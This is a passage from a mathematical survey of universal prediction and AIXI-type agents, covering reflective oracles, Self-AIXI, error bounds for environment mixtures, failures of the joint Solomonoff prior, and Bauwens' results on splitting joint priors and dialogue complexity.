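and ask the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If V(α) = 0.7 and V(β) = 0.4, the probability is 0.65, and the oracle certainly answers "yes". If β is better, it certainly answers "no". If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but either action is then optimal. With more actions, the agent compares them in pairs. An oracle machine can therefore carry out an exactly optimal policy, provided that it can also compute how much future rewards count.

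The optimal agents for priors over this class thus belong to the class. If we choose a limit-computable oracle, their policies are limit computable too. The class contains every computable environment whose percept probabilities sum to one at each step, and all its members have limit-computable one-step probabilities.

Wyeth and colleagues use this to prove convergence results for games. If all players know the rules of a repeated game, use the dominating policy as their prior over the other players' strategies and choose optimal replies, their play comes close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Players who care mostly about the current round eventually choose sides almost at random, although their definition doesn't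 require them to randomize.

When players know neither the rules nor that other players exist, the proof uses *Thompson sampling*. A player draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that environment for some time, and then draws again. For any margin of error, the probability that each player's policy is within that margin of a best response converges to 1. The proof requires prior weights that sum to exactly 1, so it does not cover the usual weights 2^−K.

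### Self-AIXI

An agent inside the class can also predict its own future actions. Catt and colleagues introduced such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It predicts percepts with a mixture ξ and its own actions with a mixture ζ over policies. In each round it picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that ζ will choose all later actions. It therefore optimizes only the next action, whereas AIXI optimizes the later ones too.

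Repeated one-step improvements can have the effect of planning further ahead. At first, ζ may predict that the agent will act poorly later. As the agent acts, ζ learns to predict that the agent will always take an improved action. Improving on a policy that already looks one step ahead amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on. Under additional assumptions, Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to optimal planning.

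One assumption is that ζ is a mixture over a class of policies that includes Self-AIXI's own. Catt and colleagues did not construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues show that the class of oracle policies satisfies this assumption, because an oracle machine can estimate the predictions of both ξ and ζ and choose between actions as before.

Another assumption concerns actions the agent does not take. Suppose Self-AIXI can stay where it is for a reward of 0.6, or enter a room and then press a button for a reward of 1. If ζ assigns pressing the button a probability of only 0.5, Self-AIXI values entering at 0.5 and stays, though an optimal planner would enter. Self-AIXI enters only if ζ comes to assign pressing the button a probability above 0.6, perhaps based on experience in other situations.

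The convergence theorem excludes such cases. It applies only if the *shortfall*, the amount by which following the self-model falls below optimal behaviour, is not too much larger after the worst action than after the actions the agent takes. If each round's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous round's, the expected shortfall after the worst action must be less than about 1.11 times the expected shortfall after the actions taken. In the example, the shortfall is 0.5 after entering and 0 after staying, so the condition fails. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that the condition also fails for Solomonoff mixtures, so the theorem does not establish that the universal version of the agent plans optimally.

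### Priors over whole universes

Self-AIXI models itself but keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation. It defines a *universe* as a probability distribution over histories, and this distribution produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. An *embedded Bayesian agent* has a mixture ρ over universes and updates it on both actions and percepts, as joint AIXI does with M.

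The agent can plan optimally in the induced environment env(ρ), which requires ρ to give every history a positive probability. Alternatively, it can plan k steps ahead and use ρ's predictions of the agent's actions after that. With k = 1, the agent resembles Self-AIXI, except that its actions also change its beliefs about the environment.

The actual universe combines the actual environment with the agent's policy. If ρ dominates it, then with probability 1 the predictions of ρ converge to those of the actual universe, in the sense that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. Predictions made after the agent has taken its next action but before the percept arrives also converge.

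Dominance is harder to achieve here than for an ordinary environment because the actual universe depends on the prior. Changing the weights in ρ can change the agent's actions and therefore the process that ρ must predict. The framework thus requires a class that contains all computable universes and all universes in which agents with priors over the class interact with a computable environment. One solution uses reflective oracles, and the other, which is new, uses an oracle that answers questions about the mixture itself.

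This second oracle answers questions about ρ, a mixture over machines that use the same oracle. The paper calls ρ a *reflective universal inductor*. Given a history h, a bit b and a fraction p, the oracle determines whether ρ predicts b after h with probability greater than p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random. The machines produce histories bit by bit. Before each bit, a machine must fix a limit on its number of questions, computed without consulting the oracle during that step. The paper proves that, under this restriction, a consistent oracle exists for every lower semicomputable prior that gives all the machines positive weight. It does not establish whether this oracle is unique for each prior.

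| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the questions | Any oracle machine | The mixture ρ |
| Missing probability | The oracle assigns it to outputs | It remains missing |
| Priors | Agents may have different priors | All agents share one prior |
| Questions before each output | No limit | A limit fixed in advance |
| Planning | Infinitely many steps | Finitely many steps |

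The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's prior because programs that run forever do not add arbitrary predictions to the mixture. The limit on questions rules out planning over infinitely many steps, but the agents' policies become nearly optimal according to their own beliefs if the number of steps grows without bound and the approximation errors shrink to zero.

### Unbounded computation and the choice of oracle

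No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, its class would contain only computable measures, and the measure that dominates the class would be a computable prior for all of them. Putnam's argument rules out such a prior. The search program can produce the oracle's answers only in the limit, and in general, we cannot compute how long it must run before an answer is nearly right.

Leike and Hutter consider limit computability a minimum requirement for an ideal agent, because we can then stop an approximating program at any time and use its current answer. Agents with a suitable reflective oracle meet this requirement. But limit computability is a weak form of approximation, and it does not specify how an agent with limited time should reason about others like itself.

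The results also depend on which oracle we choose. A machine that never prints anything leaves all its probability for the oracle to assign. Wyeth and colleagues use this freedom to show that every probability measure, however hard to compute, is in the class for some reflective oracle. For any single oracle, most measures are outside the class, because there are only countably many machines. Every computable measure is in the class for every oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any uncomputable measure is too.

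The oracle's choices also affect the prior. A short program that never prints anything has a large weight, and the oracle can turn it into any prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* does not consider this a serious problem when the true universe is computable, because the mixture still dominates that universe and the usual error bounds apply. Early predictions can still depend on choices unrelated to simplicity.

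The choice of oracle matters more when several agents interact, because the convergence proofs require all of them to use the same one. If two agents use different oracles, each agent's class may fail to contain the other's policy. Wyeth and colleagues find a shared oracle hard to justify for independent players, though they suggest it may be reasonable for players who share a culture. They consider the assumption more reasonable for an agent that predicts itself, since it can use one oracle for both its self-model and its model of the environment. The environment doesn't have to use the oracle, as long as it belongs to the agent's class.

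## Predicting percepts under arbitrary actions

An agent needs a prior whose predictions of the percepts become accurate, ideally whatever actions it takes. The mixture ξ predicts accurately in the limit for any actions, with the same error bound that Solomonoff proved for M on sequences. The joint prior M does so when the agent's policy is computable, but it can fail for other actions, even in the copy environment.

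### The error bound for ξ

We assume that the true environment μ is computable and always returns a percept, so its one-step probabilities sum to exactly 1. The agent may follow any policy, including an uncomputable one.

To compare the predictions of μ and ξ in round t, after the history h and the action a_t, we use their *relative entropy*:

D_t = Σ μ(e | h a_t) · ln( μ(e | h a_t) / ξ(e | h a_t) ),

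where the sum runs over all possible percepts e. This is the average extra loss from predicting with ξ instead of μ, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In the noisy copy environment, μ gives the two percepts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If ξ gives them 0.6 and 0.3 and loses the remaining 0.1, then D_t = 0.9 · ln 1.5 + 0.1 · ln(1/3), or about 0.26.

Hutter's proof adds up these losses along the history. One-step probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole percept sequence, so their logarithms add. For any history of n rounds,

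Σt ln( μ(e_t | h a_t) / ξ(e_t | h a_t) ) ≤ ln( μ(e1:n ‖ a1:n) / ξ(e1:n ‖ a1:n) ),

where the sum runs over rounds 1 to n and h is the history before each round. The two sides are equal if ξ(ε) = 1. By dominance, ξ(e1:n ‖ a1:n) is at least 2^−K(μ) times μ(e1:n ‖ a1:n), so the right-hand side is at most K(μ) · ln 2. This limit holds on every history of any length.

We now take averages. Since μ generates the percept e_t, the average of the logarithm in round t is D_t. Therefore

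E[ D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + … ] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2 + O(1),

where E is the average over the histories that the policy and μ produce together, and O(1) allows for a different universal machine. The policy determines which histories are likely, but its probabilities do not appear in the ratio of μ to ξ. Hutter therefore calls the actions "pure spectators".

It remains to show that a small relative entropy implies accurate predictions. Pick one percept, and let p and q be its probabilities under μ and ξ. We merge all other outcomes into one, including the outcome that no percept arrives, so that this merged outcome has probability 1 − p under μ and 1 − q under ξ. Merging outcomes never increases relative entropy, so

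D_t ≥ p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For fixed p, the right-hand side minus 2(p − q)² is a function of q with derivative (q − p) · (1/(q(1 − q)) − 4). The second factor is never negative, because q(1 − q) is at most 1/4. This function therefore decreases until q = p, where it is 0, and increases afterwards, so D_t ≥ 2(p − q)².

This holds for every percept, including the one with the largest error. Writing d_t for that largest error in round t, we get

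Σt E[ d_t² ] ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ) + O(1).

Hutter's version averages the squared errors over the percepts instead of taking the largest. In both versions the sum is finite, so the errors converge to 0 with probability 1.

Suppose K(μ) = 20 bits. The relative entropies then add up to at most 20 · ln 2, or about 13.9 nats, and the expected squared errors add up to at most about 6.9, ignoring the constant. On average, ξ's probability for some percept is off by more than 0.1 in at most 693 rounds.

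The proof fails if μ's probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than 1. Suppose μ gives each of two percepts a probability of 0.25 and produces no percept the rest of the time, while ξ gives each of them 0.5. The relative entropy is then 0.5 · ln 0.5, or about −0.35, even though both predictions are wrong by 0.25. Such negative terms could cancel positive terms from other rounds, so a small total would no longer imply small errors.

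The policy does not have to be computable, so the theorem applies to AIXI, whose actions no program can compute, and to an adversary who knows all of ξ's predictions and picks the actions to make them as bad as possible.

If the environment is deterministic, we don't need averages. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for a rule with a k-bit program, the errors 1 − ξ(e_t | h a_t) add up to at most k · ln 2 + O(1) on every sequence of inputs. The proof uses the same sum of logarithms and the inequality 1 − x ≤ ln(1/x). In their film-sorting task, k is the length of a program for the labeling rule alone, so it doesn't depend on how complex the films are.

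### Forecasts over several rounds

An agent that plans ahead also needs forecasts for several rounds at a time. The probability of the next m percepts is a product of m one-step probabilities. The product converges if each factor does, so Hutter concludes that ξ's forecasts converge for any bounded number of rounds. Like the one-step result, this result covers only the actions the agent takes.

For a related predictor, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a method that also gives a rate here. We divide the history into blocks of m rounds and treat each block as one large percept. The relative entropies of the blocks again add up to at most K(μ) · ln 2. The first block can start in any of m places, and together the resulting divisions cover every run of m consecutive rounds. The expected squared errors of all m-round forecasts therefore add up to at most m times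 the one-step bound. For an environment of 20 bits and forecasts over five rounds, this bound is about 35.

The bound grows with m because small errors compound. If ξ assigns probability 0.99 to each correct percept, it assigns about 0.95 to five correct percepts in a row, but only about 0.00004 to a thousand.

The errors eventually become small enough to prevent this. For sequences, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states *strong merging*, in which the largest difference between the two probabilities of any future event, however distant, shrinks to 0 with probability 1. The same holds for ξ once we fix the policy, but this result doesn't show how quickly the difference shrinks.

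### A criterion for single histories

These theorems allow ξ to fail on a set of histories with probability 0. Chernov and colleagues prove a theorem about individual histories that describes exactly which percept sequences look as if μ had generated them. It is an on-line version of a classical result by Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr.

The definition of randomness uses tests. A *test* is a program that, for any ε > 0, lists finite histories such that no policy has a probability above ε of ever producing one of them. An infinite history fails the test if, for every ε, it begins with one of the listed histories. The percepts in an infinite history are *on-line random* for μ if the history fails no test. In the noisy copy environment, for example, a test can list the histories in which the first n percepts all differ from their actions, with n large enough that 0.1^n is below ε.

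The theorem concerns the ratio

ξ(e1:n ‖ a1:n) / μ(e1:n ‖ a1:n).

By dominance, this ratio never falls below some positive constant. The percepts are on-line random for μ exactly when the ratio also stays below some finite constant along the whole history. We can think of the ratio as the capital of a gambler who starts with at most 1, bets according to ξ, and gets odds that are fair under μ.

Suppose every percept differs from its action, and the deterministic environment that does this has a complexity of 20 bits. After n rounds, ξ is at least 2^−20 and μ is 0.1^n, so the ratio ξ/μ is at least 10^n/2^20. This lower bound exceeds 1 after seven rounds and grows tenfold with each round. A history in which every percept matches its action isn't random either, because a tenth of the percepts should differ. Here μ is 0.9^n, and if the copy environment also has a complexity of 20 bits, the lower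 bound exceeds 1 after 132 rounds.

To prove one direction of the theorem, suppose the ratio is unbounded along some history. For any ε, a program can list all histories on which the ratio exceeds 1/ε, because ξ is lower semicomputable and μ is computable. For any deterministic policy, take the first listed history on each path the policy can follow. The values of ξ on these histories sum to at most 1, and μ is less than ε times ξ on each of them, so the policy reaches a listed history with probability below ε. The list is therefore a valid test, which the original history fails.

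For the other direction, suppose a history fails some test. For each k, run the test with ε = 4^−k. Let S_k(h) be 4^k times the highest probability, over all policies, of passing through h and producing a listed history. With a small adjustment where the agent acts, S_k is a lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure. Once a history has passed through a listed one, S_k equals 4^k · μ. The mixture of all S_k with weights 2^−k is then at least 2^k · μ. Since ξ dominates this mixture and the argument holds for every k, the ratio of ξ to μ tends to infinity. The ratio therefore either stays bounded or tends to infinity.

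A bounded ratio doesn't guarantee that the one-step predictions converge. If ξ alternated between giving the next percept twice and half the probability that μ gives it, the ratio would stay bounded but the predictions would stay wrong. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) proves that a similar failure can occur in sequence prediction. For some universal semimeasure and some computable μ, there is a random sequence on which the predictions do not converge to those of μ. Such sequences have total probability 0, so they do not contradict the bound on the expected errors. It remains open whether every universal semimeasure fails in this way.

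### Where the joint prior fails

If the policy π is computable, the joint prior M also learns the environment, because the policy and the environment together produce a computable measure on histories and Solomonoff's theorem applies. The complexity of this measure is at most about K(π) + K(μ), so the error bound is weaker than the one for ξ, which doesn't include the policy's complexity. With a policy of 1,000 bits and an environment of 20 bits, the bound on the sum of expected squared errors is about 350, compared with 6.9 for ξ.

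Solomonoff's theorem gives no guarantee for an uncomputable policy, although M does converge on some uncomputable measures. In 2011, Lattimore and colleagues settled a six-year-old open question by constructing sequences in which some bits are copies of others. Even on this simple pattern, M's probability for the copied bits can fail to converge to 1.

The construction starts with finite strings after which M assigns probability close to 1 to the sequence ending. To find one for a given n, an algorithm starts with the empty string z. It approximates M from below until either z0 or z1 has probability above 2^−n, extends z with the other bit, and repeats. Each extension avoids a string with probability above 2^−n. None of the avoided strings extends another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and the algorithm extends z fewer than 2^n times. After the last extension, z0 and z1 have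 a total probability of at most 2^(1−n).

The string z is much more probable. A short program can carry out this process and print z along the way, and it needs only n. After the last bit, it keeps searching forever and prints nothing more. The program is about K(n) bits long, so M(z) is at least about 2^−K(n). For n = 30, K(n) is about 10 bits if we ignore constants, so M(z) is at least about 2^−10, while the two continuations have at most 2^−29 between them. M therefore assigns a probability of at most about two in a million to z being followed by another bit.

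Lattimore and colleagues then join infinitely many of these strings into one sequence. The earlier strings affect M's predictions after a later one, but only by a factor that depends on the earlier strings. A large enough n for each new string outweighs this factor. M therefore gives almost no probability to any next bit at infinitely many points in this sequence.

The last step is to double every bit. A program that prints only the first n bits of the original sequence becomes one that prints the doubled sequence only up to the first copy of the nth bit. The conversion adds a fixed number of bits to the program, so these programs keep at least a fixed fraction of M's weight. Their output ends where the second copy should appear, so at infinitely many of these positions, M's probability for the correct bit is below 1 by at least a fixed amount.

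M thus fails here by losing probability, not by predicting the wrong bit. Lattimore and colleagues add that M's probability for the correct copy always stays above some positive constant. Their result holds for every universal machine. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider a wider class, which includes all lower semicomputable semimeasures that dominate the others, and suspect that some of its members do not fail in this way.

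Wyeth and Hutter apply this result to agents by reading the odd bits as actions and the even bits as percepts. The sequence is then a history of the copy environment, on which ξ never falls below 2^−20 if that environment has 20 bits. The induced environment env(M) gives this history the product of M's probabilities for the copies. Infinitely many of these factors lie below some fixed number less than 1, so the product tends to 0. If that number were 0.8, for example, 63 such factors would push the product below 2^−20. No constant c > 0 therefore satisfies env(M) ≥ c · ξ on every history, so env(M) does not dominate ξ.

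### Normalizing M

Since the failure comes from missing probability, one remedy is to rescale M's predictions so that they add up to 1. The *normalized* prior predicts the bit b after the string x with probability

M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Lattimore and colleagues prove that this prior learns every computable deterministic sub-pattern. Let f be a computable rule that reads the sequence so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If f makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all of them are correct, the normalized prior's probability for the correct bit at these positions converges to 1, even if the other bits are arbitrary.

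The proof compares M with m(x), the probability that a universal machine, given a self-delimiting program generated by coin tosses, prints exactly x and halts. M(x) also counts programs that continue after x, so it can be much larger than m(x).

Under the copying rule, the next bit after the history 00110 should be 0. Some programs for M print the wrong continuation 001101, and many of them then print further bits. We can run any such program, check its output against f, and halt right after the first bit that f rules out. Every program for the wrong continuation then prints exactly 001101, and adding more bits to the program no longer changes its output. These programs therefore behave like self-delimiting ones, and their total weight is at most a constant times m(001101).

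Changing the last bit of a string changes its complexity by at most a constant, so m(001101) and m(001100) differ by at most a constant factor. So if x is the history so far and b is the correct next bit, the normalized prior's error is at most a constant times m(xb)/M(xb). This ratio converges to 0 along every infinite sequence because a program for m must specify where the string ends, while a program for M can continue past that point.

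For this last fact, Lattimore and colleagues relied on an unpublished proof by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version, but in 2026 they gave a different proof of the theorem that also provides rates of convergence.

The rule f may run forever on some inputs, as long as it halts on every beginning of the actual sequence. This matters for environments that stop responding after certain actions. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the normalized joint prior learns every deterministic, lower semicomputable environment on any sequence of actions for which the environment keeps returning percepts. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails if f can abstain by running forever, because a program then can't always find the first wrong bit.

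### How large the errors are

The normalized prior learns these patterns more slowly than ξ. Lattimore and colleagues had hoped that its errors would add up to at most a constant times the complexity of the rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that this is false, even for an environment that returns 0 in every round. For infinitely many N, there are N actions on which the errors add up to at least a constant times

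log N / (log log N)².

This expression grows without limit, but very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 1.2 for a billion rounds. For ξ, the errors on the same environment add up to at most k · ln 2 + O(1), where k is the length of the environment's program.

Normalization therefore does not restore dominance. If the errors on a history sum to s, the product of the probabilities of the correct percepts is at most e^−s. Since s can be arbitrarily large, the environment induced by the normalized prior can give arbitrarily small values to histories on which ξ stays above a positive constant.

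The squared errors have a finite sum. If a k-bit program recognizes the pattern, the sum is at most of order k⁴ · 2^(2k). The table below compares the three priors on deterministic environments, leaving out constants.

| Prior | Sum of the errors | Sum of the squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| ξ | At most k · ln 2 | At most k · ln 2 |
| Normalized M | Can exceed any bound | At most k⁴ · 2^(2k) |
| M | Can be infinite | Can be infinite |

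Bauwens and Kuznetsov obtain their bounds from a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Alice gradually reveals how much probability M gives to the wrong continuations. Bob builds his own semimeasure B and increases it on the histories where Alice has revealed a lot of this probability. He wins if the revealed amounts stay small relative to B along every history that follows the pattern.

In Bob's winning strategy, each history contains at most about i² · 2^i positions where the revealed amount is around 2^−i times the value of B, for i = 1, 2, 3, and so on. The squares of these ratios contribute about i² · 2^−i for each i, so their sum over all i is finite. The ratios themselves contribute about i² for each i, so this strategy gives no finite bound on their sum. The result applies to M because a program can compute Bob's strategy from the pattern, so M dominates B with a constant of about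 2^−k. M's errors may therefore be about 2^k times larger than the ratios in the game, which makes the bound exponential in k.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound holds for all patterns, but they prove one for environments whose percept depends only on the latest action and can be computed within a fixed time limit. The squared errors then add up to at most a constant times k³ · (log k)⁴. The improvement comes from grouping the roughly 2^k candidate rules by majority vote, much as a learner can discard half of the remaining rules after each mistake. Bob can then handle all the rules with one strategy, without knowing which is correct.

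### Random environments

The theorem about normalized M covers only deterministic rules. In the noisy copy environment, no percept is impossible, so there is no first wrong bit at which to cut off a program's output. Lattimore and colleagues left the random case open and expected it to need a different approach. Wyeth and Hutter consider a positive answer unlikely. The question is still open for the ordinary normalized prior.

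Kusum answers this question for a predictor that is a joint prior over machines with a reflective oracle. Since these machines can compute the predictor's probabilities, Kusum can build a comparison hypothesis that uses the true environment's probabilities for each percept and copies the predictor's own probabilities for each action.

The predictor dominates this hypothesis, so its total loss on any history exceeds the hypothesis's loss by at most a constant. Both give the same probabilities to the actions, so only the percepts contribute to the difference. The rest of the proof is the same as for ξ. The expected squared errors on the percepts sum to at most ½ · ln 2 · (K(μ) + C), where C does not depend on the environment or the policy. With reflective oracles, a joint prior has essentially the same guarantee as ξ, even if the actions are uncomputable.

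The theorem also covers rules that specify only a range of probabilities. If a computable rule requires the next percept to be 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.8, the predictions approach this range under every process that satisfies the rule. They need not converge to a single number, because the rule doesn't determine one.

This proof fails for ordinary M when we construct the comparison hypothesis. M's one-step predictions are not lower semicomputable, so a hypothesis that uses them to predict the actions may not belong to the class that M dominates.

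### Joint AIXI's actions and the reverse comparison

Unnormalized M fails in the copy environment only when the actions form a special, uncomputable sequence. Joint AIXI's policy is probably uncomputable too, but Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would ever choose such actions. If joint AIXI eventually always takes action 1, which earns the reward, the whole history is computable and M learns to predict the copies. The counterexample rules out a guarantee for all action sequences, but it does not show how joint AIXI performs in practice. Wyeth and Hutter see the difficulty of proving anything about this agent as one reason Hutter defined a separate mixture over environments.

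Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that ξ does not dominate env(M) either, because treating actions as evidence should sometimes improve predictions. If they are right, each prior predicts some histories much better than the other does.

Treating actions as evidence is not enough to prove the conjecture. Suppose ν is a computable measure on histories that gives every history positive probability. Then a program can compute env(ν) by division, however much ν's actions reveal about its percepts. This makes env(ν) an ordinary computable environment in which the percepts depend on the actions, and ξ dominates it. A proof of the conjecture would therefore have to use the hypotheses in M that are lower semicomputable but not computable.

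## Whether the joint prior splits into an action part and a percept part

Any joint distribution over histories is the product of a policy and an environment, which we obtain by separating its one-step probabilities for actions from those for percepts. For M, the percept part is env(M). If we write pol(M) for the action part, then

M(a1 e1 … a_t e_t) = M(ε) · pol(M)(a1:t ‖ e<t) · env(M)(e1:t ‖ a1:t).

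Each side also has its own universal mixture. For environments this is ξ, and we write ζ for the weighted mixture of all lower semicomputable policies. M dominates the product ζ·ξ, the prior that treats policy and environment as independent, but Bauwens proved in 2013 that ζ·ξ does not dominate M. If the two agreed up to a constant factor, a joint prior would add almost nothing to two separate models, one of the agent and one of the world.

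### Computable priors split exactly

Suppose the histories 00, 01, 10 and 11 of a single round have probabilities 0.30, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.48. The action part then gives action 0 a probability of 0.4 and action 1 a probability of 0.6. The percept part gives percept 0 a probability of 0.75 after action 0 and 0.2 after action 1. Multiplying the two parts gives back the original probabilities, for example 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30.

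Bauwens proves that every computable semimeasure is the product of a computable policy and a computable environment. ζ dominates the policy and ξ dominates the environment, so ζ·ξ dominates the original semimeasure. Two separate universal mixtures therefore do as well as a joint prior for any computable hypothesis, up to a constant factor.

If we can only approximate a semimeasure from below, our estimates of its one-step probabilities can fall as well as rise, so its action part and percept part may not be lower semicomputable.

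### A game with one round

Bauwens turns this difficulty into a game. Alice assigns probabilities totaling at most 3/4 to the four histories 00, 01, 10 and 11. Bob builds a policy π with π(0) + π(1) ≤ 1 and an environment ν with ν(0 | a) + ν(1 | a) ≤ 1 for each action a. For example, ν(0 | 1) is the probability of percept 0 after action 1. Both players can raise their numbers at any time but never lower them. Bob wins if his product π·ν ends up above Alice's number on all four histories.

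If Alice had to reveal all her numbers at the start, Bob could win. Here are his replies to two of her possible choices:

| Alice's numbers | Bob's policy | Bob's environment | Bob's products on these histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 on 00, 1/2 on 11 | π(0) = 1/3, π(1) = 2/3 | Percept equals action with probability 0.9 | 0.3 and 0.6 |
| 1/4 on 00, 1/2 on 01 | π(0) = 0.9, π(1) = 0.1 | ν(0 \| 0) = 1/3, ν(1 \| 0) = 2/3, and 1/2 each after action 1 | 0.3 and 0.6 |

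Alice wins by putting 1/4 on 00 and waiting for Bob to respond. His product on 00, π(0)ν(0 | 0), must exceed 1/4, so he has to raise at least one of the two factors above 1/2.

If Bob raises π(0), Alice puts 1/2 on 11. He has less than 1/2 left for π(1), so his product on 11 stays below 1/2 whatever his environment does. If he raises ν(0 | 0), she puts 1/2 on 01, and his product there stays below 1/2 because ν(1 | 0) does. In both cases she has assigned exactly 3/4 in total and Bob fails on one history. He needs a small π(0) if she chooses 11 and a small ν(0 | 0) if she chooses 01, but he has to set both values before he knows her choice.

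### Repeating the game

To get an unbounded gap, Bauwens repeats the argument in every round, with ζ and ξ in Bob's place. The construction keeps an upper bound o on ζ and an upper bound e on ξ along the history. Both start at 1. In each round, we approximate ζ and ξ from below and watch their values for the continuation 00:

- If ζ exceeds o/2 first, the next action and percept are 11, and o halves.
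- If ξ exceeds e/2 first, they are 01, and e halves.
- If neither ever happens, they are 00, and both bounds halve.

The product o·e therefore falls to a quarter of its value if the round is 00, and to half if it is 11 or 01. Only one of 11 and 01 can be a candidate after any given history, so the fractions add up to at most 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. This leaves room to multiply by 4/3 in every round, which gives a lower semicomputable semimeasure P with P = (4/3)^t · o·e after t rounds. Along the constructed history,

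ζ·ξ ≤ o·e = (3/4)^t · P,

and M dominates P. The product ζ·ξ thus falls below M by a factor of (3/4)^t over 2t bits, up to a constant. After 24 rounds, the gap is a factor of about 1,000. In terms of total loss, M saves at least log2(4/3), or about 0.415 bits per round, compared with separate universal predictors for the actions and the percepts.

The history can't be computable. If it were, one computable policy would always choose its actions and one computable environment would always return its percepts, so ζ·ξ would stay above a positive constant. But a program can find the history in the limit, because once its guesses for the earlier rounds have settled, its guess for the next round changes at most once.

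### The two halves of a dialogue

The same gap appears in program lengths, because on-line complexity is close to the negative logarithm of the corresponding universal mixture. Let C be the length of the shortest program for a whole string. The *dialogue complexity* is the length of the shortest interactive program for the odd bits, which receives the even bits as they arrive, plus the length of the corresponding program for the even bits.

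Bauwens compares this to two actors learning a play. If the play consists of two independent monologues, their combined effort is about the same as that of one person learning the whole script. In a dialogue, each actor hears the other's line before having to remember their own, which should make the task easier. Yet actors who have studied only their own lines can often recite the whole play.

By the theorem, for every ε > 0 there is an infinite sequence such that, in every sufficiently long beginning, each side of the dialogue needs at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information in that whole beginning. With ε = 0.01, if the whole play takes 1,000 bits, each actor must learn at least 990. Neither needs more than 1,000 bits plus a constant, because each can learn the whole play.

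The proof uses a variant of the game in which Alice opens with a much smaller number. She wins if Bob's product on some history is below her own number raised to the power 1.6. She puts 1/1024 on 00. Bob's product must then exceed 2^−16, so one of his two factors must exceed 2^−8, or 4/1024. Alice responds with 1022/1024 on 11 or 01, chosen so that Bob has less than 1020/1024 left for the factor he needs there. His limit is about 0.996, while her number to the power 1.6 is about 0.997, so she wins. Repeating the game gives a dialogue complexity of at least about 1.6 times C, and smaller openings bring the ratio as close to 2 as we like.

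The excess disappears if we swap the two bits in each pair. In Alice's strategies, the second bit is 1 only if she has made a second move. If it is 1, we can rerun the approximations, find which of Bob's factors crossed its limit first, and work out the first bit. If the second bit is 0, so is the first. A fixed program can therefore compute each first bit from the second bit and the earlier history. After the swap, one side of the dialogue carries all the information, up to a logarithmic term, and the other side needs only a constant number of bits.

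Shannon entropy doesn't distinguish the two orders, because H(X) + H(Y | X) and H(Y) + H(X | Y) both equal H(X, Y). Bauwens suggests a use for the difference in program length. Suppose we record signals from two parts of a brain, but too coarsely to tell which part replies to which. We could compare the dialogue complexity of both orders and prefer the order with the lower value. Bauwens warns that the example depends heavily on the shortest models being uncomputable, so practical methods can't simply copy it.

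### How large the excess can be

Let the *excess* be the dialogue complexity minus C. A string of N bits has N/2 rounds, so the factor of 4/3 per round gives an excess of ½·log2(4/3)·N, or about 0.207·N, minus a logarithmic term.

A better opening raises this figure. Alice puts 1/9 on both 00 and 10. Once Bob's products exceed 1/9 on both, she puts 4/9 on 11 if π(0) ≥ π(1), and on 01 otherwise. Suppose π(0) ≥ π(1). Then π(0)·ν(0 | 1) is at least π(1)·ν(0 | 1), which is Bob's product on 10 and so exceeds 1/9. To win, he would also need π(1)·ν(1 | 1) > 4/9. By Cauchy's inequality,

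(π(0) + π(1)) · (ν(0 | 1) + ν(1 | 1)) > (√(1/9) + √(4/9))² = 1,

which is impossible because neither sum can exceed 1. The case π(0) < π(1) is similar. Alice now spends only 2/3, so the gap grows by a factor of 3/2 per round and the excess rises to about 0.292·N. The result about swapping the bits becomes weaker, however. For a single round, 2/3 is the best possible, since Bob wins if Alice's total is any smaller.

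The excess is at most N/2 plus a constant, because one side needs at most C bits and the other can store its N/2 symbols directly. Bauwens proves that the maximum is a smaller fraction of N, and a numerical search gives a bound of 0.491·N. For long strings, the largest possible excess therefore lies between about 0.292 and 0.491 bits per symbol. Bauwens leaves the exact value open.

*Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive* (Bauwens and Maria Marchenko, 2025) cites the 2013 result with a larger constant, giving an excess of N·log2(4/3), or about 415 bits for a string of 1,000 bits. The 2013 proof gives half of this, about 207 bits, because the factor of 4/3 applies to each pair of bits. The discrepancy probably arises because n counts pairs in the proof and bits in the later statement. An excess of 0.415·N would be compatible with the upper bound, but the 2013 proofs establish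 at most 0.292·N.

### Muchnik's paradox

The failure first came up in the theory of randomness. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* if no gambler who bets on its bits at even odds, and may also throw money away, can become arbitrarily rich with a strategy whose capital is lower semicomputable. *Algorithmic randomness and splitting of supermartingales* (Muchnik, 2008) constructs a sequence that is not random, although no such gambler can become arbitrarily rich by betting only on the odd-numbered bits, or only on the even-numbered bits, even when they see all the earlier bits.

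Muchnik describes two referees who toss a coin on alternate days. If each does the job well, we would expect the whole series of tosses to be random. In this example the series is not random, yet we can't blame either referee.

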